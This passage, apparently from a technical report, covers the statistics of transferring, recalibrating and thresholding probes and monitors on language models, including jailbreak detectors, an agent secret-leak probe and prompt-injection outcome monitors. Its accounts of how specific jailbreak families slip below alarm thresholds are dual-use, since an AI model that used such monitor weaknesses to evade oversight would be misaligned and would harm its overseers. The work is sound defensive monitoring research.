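In a refit transfer test, the developer may use labelled examples from the new model family to fit the detector's weights, but the rest of the procedure stays fixed. A rule such as "read the layer halfway through the model" has to be chosen using only the other families. Otherwise the test measures how well the developer can tune a detector by hand for each new model.

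Models of different sizes in the same family are not independent because they usually share training data, a tokeniser and most of their design. Bakker and Louizos's results support this. On the safety tests, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.849 when moved within a family and 0.808 between families. In another experiment, they hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors of two models using only the angles between anchors. They recovered 47% of the matches within families and 5% between families on Toxic-chat, and 21% and 10% on BeaverTails.

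The usual correction for clustered data shows how much this matters. With $k$ families of $m$ models each, and a correlation of $r$ between results from the same family, the effective number of independent models is

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Five families with four sizes each make 20 models. If the correlation $r$ between results within a family is 0.8, these models provide about as much evidence as 6 independent ones. Testing several sizes is still useful because a detector can fail on just one of them. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although most of the other models gave much better results.

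A detector may face a new model family and a new domain at the same time, and this combination needs its own test. When transferred between the two sets of safety prompts, Bakker and Louizos's probes averaged 0.779 on the same model and 0.701 on a different one.

### What five successes can show

Suppose a detector passes on all five families tested, with "pass" defined in advance, for example as an AUROC of at least 0.75. If it would fail on a share $p$ of all families, and the five were random draws, the chance of five passes would be $(1-p)^5$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

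$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

Five successes out of five therefore can't rule out failure on 45% of families. The limit falls slowly as the number of families grows:

| Families tested, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Suppose a detector succeeds on four model sizes from each of five families. A developer who counted these as 20 independent successes would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 14%, but the data support a limit of only 45%, because there are only five independent families. If the detector failed on one of the five families, the limit would rise to 66%.

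Even these limits are too optimistic if future model families are harder for the detector than the tested ones. Researchers choose models that are open, popular and small enough for their hardware rather than sampling at random, and many of these models have similar designs and overlapping training data. Future models may differ from them in ways that affect the detector. Gabriel and colleagues included one model that doesn't use attention, Mamba, and the four pairs that included it had the lowest agreement about which texts were similar. In the maths test on new families, frozen transfer failed on GPT-OSS, the only mixture-of-experts model.

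A developer who can include only five model families should choose them to be as different as possible, with at least one that has an unusual architecture and one that had unusual training. An operator who already knows which model will be used can do better than with any number of other families by labeling a few hundred cases from that model and testing the locked detector on them.

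## Recalibrating the score when the task or model changes

Labels from a new domain or model can be used both to test the detector and to correct its probabilities, which often become inaccurate even when the detector still ranks cases well. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports this pattern in probes trained on English problems to predict whether a model would solve them. The probes still ranked problems in other languages usefully, but their probabilities were much less accurate than those of probes trained in each language. Recalibration adjusts the score so that its probabilities match observed frequencies again, and the right adjustment depends on what has changed.

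### How a shifted signal changes the odds

Logistic regression works in log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a new model raises one signal by $d$ of its old standard deviations in every text, while the true risk stays the same. If the signal has weight $w$, the predicted log-odds rise by $w \cdot d$, which multiplies the odds by $e^{wd}$. With $w = 1.5$ and $d = 1$, the odds rise about 4.5-fold, so a predicted probability of 0.20 becomes 0.53.

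In a composite, the shifts add up to $\sum_j w_j d_j$. The invented three-signal detector had weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.3. If all three signals rise by half a standard deviation, the log-odds rise by 0.35. If the attention signal falls by half a standard deviation while the other two rise by the same amount, the log-odds rise by 0.85, which more than doubles the odds. Small shifts in individual signals can therefore add up to a large change in the score, and large shifts can cancel.

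Normal scores often shift with the task. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for hidden malicious behaviour that uses the share of a smaller model's suggested tokens that the main model accepts. On ordinary prompts, this share averaged about 0.68 for news summaries and 0.83 for maths problems. Malicious cases scored far below both, so the signal still worked, but a threshold set on one task could be badly wrong for the other.

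A signal's spread can change too. If every signal varies twice as much as before, every $w \cdot z$ doubles, and the probabilities move too close to 0 and 1.

An observed shift doesn't always need correcting. If answers in a new domain draw less on their source documents and are less reliable for that reason, their scores should rise. Without labels, a developer can't tell this apart from a harmless change in the signal's usual level.

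### How a new base rate changes the odds

By Bayes' rule, a case's log-odds are the sum of two parts: the evidence from its signals and the log-odds of the base rate. If only the base rate changes, the correction is to replace the second part:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(\text{old rate}) + \text{logit}(\text{new rate})$$

If a score of 0.80 came from data with a base rate of 50% and the new base rate is 5%, the corrected probability is about 0.17. The score's log-odds are 1.39, and the log-odds of the base rate fall from 0 to −2.94, which gives corrected log-odds of −1.56. At a new base rate of 1%, the probability would be 0.04.

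The "old rate" is the one the fitting procedure effectively used, which may differ from the rate in the data. Developers often repeat examples of the rarer class or give them extra weight so that both classes count equally. If only 10% of the development cases were positive, the old rate is then still 50%, and a score of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 0.10. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration figures for its probes and treats their outputs only as scores for ranking.

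The developer also has to estimate the new base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, suggests 50 to 200 labelled examples. Samples of that size leave a lot of uncertainty when positives are rare. If 5 of 100 random cases are positive, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, and the corrected value of the 0.80 score could range from 0.06 to 0.34.

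The usual way to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled cases is expectation-maximisation (EM), which works if only the base rate has changed. EM starts with a guess at the rate, corrects every score using the formula, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. If a signal has also shifted upwards, the higher scores inflate the estimated base rate, and the correction then raises the scores further.

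*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) compares these corrections on text emotion classifiers that were moved from one dataset to another. The classifiers don't use internal signals, but the statistical problem is the same. The base-rate formula removed about half of the extra error caused by the move, while EM made the error worse. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), another study of text classifiers, EM lowered the average calibration error on a dataset of hateful posts only slightly, from 0.271 to 0.254. A method that combined EM with calibration on labelled data reached 0.071.

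### Measuring calibration

Two numbers describe the most common errors. To find them, the developer fits a logistic regression that predicts the true label from the detector's log-odds on new cases:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + c \cdot \text{logit}(p)$$

The calibration slope is $c$, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, which is typical of overfitted weights, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when the developer fixes $c$ at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high on average. In the ten-case example near the start, score A has an intercept of 0 because its average prediction equals the base rate. Score B, whose bias is 2 higher, has an intercept of −2.

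AI papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the developer sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The result depends on the bins. For score A's ten cases:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| one bin of ten cases | 0.00 |
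| two bins of five | 0.04 |
| five bins of two | 0.12 |
| ten bins of one | 0.30 |

With few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel, and with many, each bin has so few cases that chance produces large gaps between predicted and observed rates even when the probabilities are perfect. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same kind of bins and similar numbers of cases.

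A score can also have a low ECE without containing any information. If a detector gave all ten cases a probability of 0.40, they would all fall into one bin and the ECE would be 0. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on the log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label (1 or 0). The Brier score penalises both bad probabilities and a failure to separate the cases. It is 0.138 for score A, 0.240 for the constant 0.40 and 0.264 for score B. Score B therefore gives worse probabilities than the constant, despite its AUROC of 0.875.

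### HalluScan's best-calibrated method

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports an example of good calibration with almost no ranking ability. It compared six hallucination detectors on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The detectors use the models' outputs or other models' judgements, not activations or attention.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own answer | 0.688 | 0.390 |
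| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Classifier that checks whether evidence supports the claims | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy (how much five answers differ in meaning) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Checking claims against retrieved documents | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy has by far the lowest ECE, but with an AUROC of 0.527 it ranks cases little better than chance. Cherif suggests that its probabilities may be more useful than the self-rating method's for decisions that weigh risks. This seems wrong, because the probabilities barely distinguish one answer from another. A developer could correct the self-rating method's probabilities with a modest number of labels, but no recalibration would make semantic entropy rank well.

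The 0.083 is also complicated by a reversal of the scores. Semantic entropy originally ranked the answers the wrong way round, so Cherif replaced each score $s$ with $1-s$. This generally affects calibration, although the paper states that it does not. If 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are hallucinated, that score is accurate, but the reversal changes it to 0.1, which is badly wrong for the same answers.

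Pooling the domains can also hide poor calibration within each one. The models hallucinated on 93% of the science questions, 74% of the open-domain questions and 2.5% of the commonsense questions, or about 57% overall. A detector that always predicted 0.57 would have an ECE near 0 across all 600 answers, but about 0.54 on the commonsense questions alone. Calibration, like AUROC, therefore needs a separate figure for each domain.

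Cherif also chose thresholds on one domain and applied them to the others. The thresholds chosen on science averaged an F1 of 0.82 on open-domain questions and 0.06 on commonsense ones. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.85 and 0.05, so these figures mostly reflect the base rates and are weak evidence about whether the thresholds transferred.

### Choosing a correction

The main options differ in how much of the detector they change. The label counts are rough guides for a random sample from the new domain or model.

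| Correction | What it changes | New labels | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | which scores raise an alarm | confirmed negatives, to restore the FPR | probabilities, ranking |
| Intercept | adds one number to all log-odds | 50–200, more if positives are rare | probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious, ranking |
| Platt scaling | multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another | 100 or more, with dozens from each class | errors that follow a more complicated curve, ranking |
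| Isotonic regression | maps scores to probabilities with any rising step function | many hundreds | ranking |
| Rescaled signals | the mean and standard deviation of each signal | none if the mix of cases is known | a changed base rate, a signal whose meaning has changed |
| Refitted weights | the whole formula | hundreds for a few signals, more for many | information that the signals don't contain |

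An intercept is often the best place to start because it corrects for a new base rate and a uniform signal shift together, so the developer doesn't have to know which one caused the problem. How precisely the developer can estimate it depends mostly on the number of positives. With $n$ labels and a base rate of $\pi$, its standard error is at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

With 100 labels, the standard error of the log-odds correction is 0.20 at a base rate of 50% and 0.46 at 5%. At 5%, the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, and it would take about 530 labels to match the precision that 100 labels give at 50%. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set for one dataset, but a dataset with rare positives needed more because small samples often contained none. If 2% of cases are positive, 50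 random labels will include no positives 36% of the time.

Platt scaling corrects probabilities using the equation for the calibration slope. It fits $a$ and $c$ on labelled cases and replaces $p$ with $\text{sigmoid}(a + c \cdot \text{logit}(p))$. The ranking stays the same as long as $c$ is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of seven models' stated probabilities by factors of 1.3 to 10.9 and left their ranking almost unchanged. Estimating the slope takes a fair number of labels. For a moderately good detector and 100 balanced cases, the slope's standard error is about 0.2, so a detector with a perfect slope of 1 could easily have an estimated slope of 0.7 or 1.3 and appear to need correction.

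Whether the extra flexibility helps depends on the data. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* gives the excess Brier score, meaning the extra error compared with a classifier trained on the new dataset, for two pairs of datasets:

| Move | No correction | Intercept | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER to GoEmotions | 0.172 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| XED to BRIGHTER | 0.191 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.047 |

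In the first case, adjusting one number corrected nearly all of the error. In the second, a substantial error remained even after isotonic regression, and collecting more labels for calibration hardly reduced it. The two datasets' annotators may have used the same emotion label to mean different things. If so, no adjustment of the probabilities could make the classifier agree with the new labels.

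Before choosing a method, the developer should use a labelled sample to check the AUROC, the intercept and the slope. If the AUROC is still good and the slope is close to 1, adjusting the intercept is enough. If the slope is clearly off, the developer should use Platt scaling. If the AUROC is low, the developer should refit the detector, provided that the refitted version does much better on the new cases. Spreading the labels widely also helps when refitting. In the cross-lingual study, using the same number of labels from several languages instead of English alone reduced the average Brier score from 0.171 to 0.154 and lowered the ECE for all eight models.

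Developers should also compare any improvement with a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the more common class. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe's ECE was 0.81 and its accuracy at the old threshold was 13.8%. Choosing a threshold on the new benchmark raised accuracy to 86.8%. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, which would happen if the old threshold put every case in the rarer class and the new one put nearly every case in the more common class. The probe may still rank cases well, but these two accuracies are not evidence that it does.

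The same study found that recalibrating the probe with new labels made it slightly less accurate when the base rate already matched that of the data used to scale it, presumably because a small sample adds error.

### Rescaling signals without labels

Rescaling the signals for each new model or domain, as described earlier, needs only unlabelled texts, but it can distort scores because a signal's mean also depends on the proportion of positives. Suppose a signal averages 0 for harmless texts and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the development data contains equal numbers of both, the signal's overall mean is 1 and its overall standard deviation is 1.41. A correctly fitted detector then gives a typical harmless text a score of 0.12. If the developer rescales using live traffic in which 1% of texts are harmful, the mean falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation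 to 1.02. The same harmless text now gets a score of 0.49, although neither the text nor its raw signal has changed.

Shire and Kim studied probes on updated models, rescaling the inputs of frozen probes in nine tests with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate (FPR). When they used texts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the probes' training data, the FPR was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the FPR was 5 to 10 times its target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. In eight of the nine tests, this was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

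Another option that needs no labels is to keep flagging the same share of traffic. If the old threshold flagged the top 2%, the developer sets the new one to flag the top 2% as well. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kept the FPR within 10% of its target while 1% of prompts were harmful. When they raised that share to 5%, the extra harmful prompts filled the fixed quota of flags, and the probes' TPR fell to between 21% and 32%.

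Resetting the threshold on benign prompts was the most reliable repair. It brought the FPR to within 4% of its target in all nine tests, but it did not always restore detection. For one update of Mistral-7B, the TPR was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. Resetting the threshold also does not correct errors in the probabilities.

These experiments also show why adjusting only the intercept may not be enough after a model update. Shire and Kim tested whether simple changes in the benign scores could reproduce each new FPR. The rate had clearly moved in 120 combinations of layer and update. A shift in the mean alone came within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 32 of them, while a shift combined with a change in spread did so in 103. The combination matters most far out in the tail, where alarm thresholds usually are. If benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold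 gives an FPR of 1%, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the FPR to 3.4%, a 30% increase in spread raises it to 3.7%, and both together raise it to 8%.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

The recalibration described so far doesn't change the ranking within a domain. But if one detector serves several domains, a signal whose usual level differs between them also ranks the pooled cases badly. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove those differences without estimating a mean for each domain.

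The researchers used three individual signals from Llama-3.1-8B. The "hidden score" measures how much space the activations of a text's tokens span, "matrix entropy" measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions, and the "attention score" measures how much each token attends to itself. The model read prepared numerical answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word appeared in a list. They made some answers wrong by adding or subtracting a whole number.

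To normalise a signal, they changed the number in an answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 and computed the signal for each of the six altered copies. They then measured how far the original's value $f$ was from the copies' mean $\mu$, in units of the copies' standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A correct answer should have a lower value than its altered copies, whatever the usual level in its domain. The AUROCs for the smallest errors were:

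| Signal | Multiplication | Dates | Counting | All three | All three, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The gains were 34 points for the attention score and about 40 for the other two. Yeats and colleagues present the normalisation as a way to reduce the effect of changing domains, but that can't explain all of the improvement. Perfectly aligning the three domains would have raised the hidden score only to about 0.7, roughly the average of its separate results, and the normalised version beats the original even on multiplication alone. Most of the improvement probably comes from the comparison itself, which adds information about whether this number is more natural to the model than its neighbours.

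The test also suits the method unusually well, because if an answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of the six copies contains the correct number. Real hallucinations are rarely one small step away from the truth, and for an answer in ordinary prose, someone has to decide which words to change and how to replace them. The researchers also reported results for the best layer for each signal, which they chose on the same data. The method requires the model to process several versions of every answer. The result is a good reason to try the method in a composite, but a developer shouldn't expect gains of this size.

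### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Resetting the threshold on benign prompts worked well for Shire and Kim because those prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, examined what happens when they don't. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content that it would normally refuse. The study covers twelve families of jailbreaks, four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and four detectors that read internal signals:

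- **MTK** compares a prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. In each layer, it ranks all of them by their similarity to the new prompt and records the average rank of the closest benign ones. An anomaly detector combines the layers' values into one score, which makes MTK a kind of composite.
- **GradSafe** compares the model's gradients, which show how its weights would change if it were trained on the prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
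- **HiddenDetect** looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- **A linear probe** uses the activations of one layer and learns from MTK's reference prompts.

The researchers first set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on prompts that real users had written, from a collection called ToxicChat:

| Detector | FPR on real-user prompts, lowest to highest model |
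|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6%–27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8%–30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4%–19.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6%–9.8% |

The curated prompts had lower scores than the real-user prompts. If the scores of benign prompts were normally distributed, MTK's rates would correspond to a shift of only 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. For MTK and the probe, the difference may arise partly because both also used other Dolly prompts as benign references. On WildChat, a second collection of real-user prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of model and detector, counting a fifth detector that uses only the text.

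A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat and got lower FPRs than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but still imperfectly.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's FPR on separate ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered the linear probe's average TPR over the twelve families from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier rates had depended partly on a threshold that also flagged far too many benign prompts.

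The averages hide much larger gaps between families. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of its prompts. Most of these prompts scored higher than most benign ones, but not high enough to reach the top 5% of benign scores. On Llama-2, so many SAA scores were just below the threshold that raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased detection from 11% to 100%. In 11 of the 16 combinations of model and internal detector, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. At a target FPR of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Recalibration could not have closed these gaps, because it moves the threshold without changing how prompts are ranked, so it can only trade detection against false alarms.

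### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's reference prompts help determine every score, so they are development data. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference prompts for Mistral while keeping the test prompts fixed. The share of SAA prompts that MTK caught ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the draw.

They then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with examples from the SAA family and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell shows the TPR for SAA, followed by the average TPR for the other eleven families:

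| Reference prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| SAA examples | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On three models, the new examples solved the problem for SAA but moderately reduced detection of the other families. On Llama-2, the control caused the same reduction, so the SAA examples don't seem to be responsible for it there. On Mistral, adding the examples reduced detection of the other families from 47% to 10% and didn't help with SAA.

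The published MTK results may also be partly due to a lucky random seed. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds, which determine the reference prompts and several other choices. By average AUROC, the seed in MTK's released configuration ranked first for three models and second for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the developers chose it, but a typical seed would have performed worse. Adding examples of a new attack to a reference set creates a new detector, so the developer has to reset the threshold and retest every attack family, including those the old detector caught.

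## Setting an alarm threshold from limited data

Resetting a detector's threshold on benign cases can bring its false positive rate back to its target, but only if the developer has enough of those cases. The threshold depends on the few benign cases that score highest. At a target rate of 1%, only about three cases in a sample of 300 would score above the threshold.

### Why the threshold needs its own cases

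Because of overfitting, new negatives tend to score higher than those used to fit the weights, so a threshold set to flag 5% of the fitting negatives will usually flag more than 5% of new ones.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a probe that predicts when an AI agent is about to reveal a secret to another agent that keeps asking for it. Raghav wanted the probe to raise a false alarm in about 5% of the episodes where the agent never gives in. When the alarm threshold was set on the episodes used to train the probe, the false alarm rate in the test was 29%.

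The usual solution is to fit the classifier without some of the negatives and use those to set the threshold. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) fit the classifier on all the positives and half the negatives, then set the threshold on the other half. This suits detectors with few positive examples, because the false positive rate depends only on negatives.

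Another option is to score each case with a probe trained on the other cross-validation folds and set the threshold on those scores, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does. The final probe can then be fitted on all the data. However, it may score cases slightly differently from the probes used to set the threshold, so the guarantees below would hold only approximately.

Even with separate negatives, a threshold that just meets the target false positive rate on those negatives is too low about half the time. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 negatives each, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of the negatives in the dataset exceeded it. They fitted no weights, so only the threshold could overfit. The true false positive rate was still above 5% in roughly half of the datasets, because some samples of negatives happen to have low scores. A developer who wants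 to be confident of staying under 5% needs a higher threshold.

### The smallest usable sample

The most cautious threshold that a sample can supply is its highest negative score. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only above that score, and let $c$ be the score that a share α of all negatives exceed. The true FPR can be above α only if the threshold is below $c$, which means that all $m$ negatives in the sample scored below $c$. Each one does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so if they are independent, the chance that all of them do is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this chance at or below δ, the developer needs

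$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With δ = 0.05, which gives 95% confidence, the minimum sizes are:

| Limit on the FPR | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer negatives than this, the sample can't support any finite threshold at that limit and confidence. The same calculation applies to a detector that passes on every model family tested, where ruling out failure on more than 5% of families also took 59 successes. Engineers use this calculation too. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) discusses taking the highest of 59 simulated results as a limit that should cover 95% of outcomes, and notes that a second set of 59 has an even chance of producing a higher maximum.

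These negatives are in addition to the cases needed to fit the weights. Their number does not affect how many positives the detector will catch.

### Larger samples allow a lower threshold

A threshold set at the highest of 59 negative scores is usually stricter than necessary. The true FPR averages 1/60, or 1.7%, when the developer would have accepted 5%, so the detector misses some positives that a lower threshold would catch. With more negatives, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score, or the tenth-highest, and still be confident of staying within the limit.

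Suppose the threshold is the $r$-th highest score. The true FPR is above α only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ negatives score above $c$. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so the developer chooses the largest $r$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j}\,\alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{m-j} \le \delta$$

With 100 negatives and a 5% limit, the chance that none scores above $c$ is 0.6%, that exactly one does is 3.1%, and that exactly two do is 8.1%. Setting the threshold at the second-highest score therefore carries a 3.7% risk of exceeding the limit, which is acceptable, while setting it at the third-highest carries a risk of 11.8%. Statisticians call this an order-statistic rule because it depends only on the ranks of the scores, whatever their distribution. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) attributes the method to a 1941 paper by Wilks and notes that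 it is often stricter than intended in small samples because $r$ has to be a whole number.

The table shows the benefit of the extra negatives. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed and that positives score two standard deviations higher than negatives on average (an AUROC of 0.92).

| Negatives | Threshold for a 5% limit | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
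| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 48% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 59% |
| unlimited | exact 5% point | 5.0% | 64% |

A weaker guarantee requires less data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) distinguish a threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit on average, over many possible calibration samples, from one that does so with high probability. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which looks for coordinated groups of agents in web traffic and uses no internal signals, applies the average rule to 299 benign traffic streams with a 1% limit, which puts the threshold at the third-highest score. The FPR then averages 1%, but it has a 42% chance of exceeding 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require setting the threshold at the highest score.

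Both guarantees hold only if the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases the detector is used on. The earlier thresholds were set on curated prompts, so they failed on real users' prompts.

Ordinary traffic is the natural source of negatives, but it may contain some positives. If 1 in 1,000 cases is positive, a sample of 299 includes at least one 26% of the time, and that case may well have the highest score. It would then set the threshold too high and cause missed detections. Only the highest-scoring cases can affect the threshold, so the developer can prevent this without labeling the whole sample. They can check cases from the highest score down, removing positives, until they reach the required rank.

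### False alarms per row and per task

A detector may score every step of an agent's task. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

| Chances of an alarm in one task | Tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The steps of one task are rarely independent. If each of ten steps has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. The developer therefore has to measure the rate per task directly. In Raghav's test, harmless episodes had a median of 23 scored steps. At a 5% rate per step, about 69% of these episodes would have had a false alarm if the steps were independent, but the actual figure was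 59%.

If an alarm stops the whole task, the false-alarm limit should apply to tasks. The developer takes the highest score from each harmless task and applies the order-statistic rule to those scores. A task with 23 steps then counts as one calibration case, so a 5% limit requires 59 independent tasks.

Limiting false alarms per episode rather than per step makes the threshold much stricter. Raghav's probe flagged 31 of 38 steps in which the agent leaked the secret when the threshold was set per step. With a threshold that allowed a false alarm in about one in twenty harmless episodes, it raised an alarm in time in only 10 of the 38 episodes with a leak. Even this result may be slightly optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes. Requiring a text-based detector to agree with the probe did not help, and the best such pair caught 9.

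### Four monitors with locked thresholds

Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks and compared three monitors on each: one that uses text and other visible information, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. The combined monitor is similar to the composites in earlier sections but simpler, with one internal signal and one text-based score.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case | Calibration negatives |
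|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | whether a text describes a high-stakes situation | one text | 69 |
| LASR | whether a model will refuse a request | one request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted by an attacker | up to ten attempts at one task | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a web agent will fail its task | one task template | 23 |

Gao fitted the combination on predictions for cases that the text monitor and probe had not been trained on, and set every threshold on separate negatives with 95% confidence. In all settings except MUP, the text monitor also had help from a 14-billion-parameter language model that forecast the outcome. Each cell in the last two columns below shows the FPR on the test cases, followed by the TPR:

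| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Threshold for a 5% limit | Threshold for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| | probe | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| | combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
| | probe | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| | combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
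| | probe | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| | combined | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | text | 0.850 | none | none |
| | probe | 0.874 | none | none |
| | combined | 0.871 | none | none |

AUROC is a poor guide to the TPR here. The text monitor on MUP had a higher AUROC than any monitor on LASR, but at the 5% FPR limit it caught 38% of positives, while the LASR monitors caught 61% to 72%. The small calibration sample is probably part of the reason. With 69 negatives, the threshold had to be the highest score, and the actual FPRs were 1% or less. With more negatives, Gao could have set a lower threshold and caught more positives within the limit.

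On LASR, the probe missed refused requests mainly because many of them scored no higher than the top few percent of other requests, not because calibration data was limited. Its true positive rate at the 5% false-positive limit was 72%, and dropping the safety margin would have raised it only to 75%.

The combined monitor clearly beat both of its parts only on MUP. At the 5% limit, it caught 26 percentage points more positives than the text monitor (95% interval 15 to 43) and 14 more than the probe, with fewer false alarms than the probe. Its advantage over the text monitor shrank to 8 points at the 10% limit, with an interval that includes zero. On LASR, it beat the text monitor by 11 points at the 5% limit, but adding text to the probe gained almost nothing. On AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, its AUROC was slightly lower than the probe's.

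Gao also tried training the LASR probe to rank cases well only at low FPRs. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it raised the TPR from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, so these figures only illustrate that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions.

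### Two ways to miss the false-alarm limit

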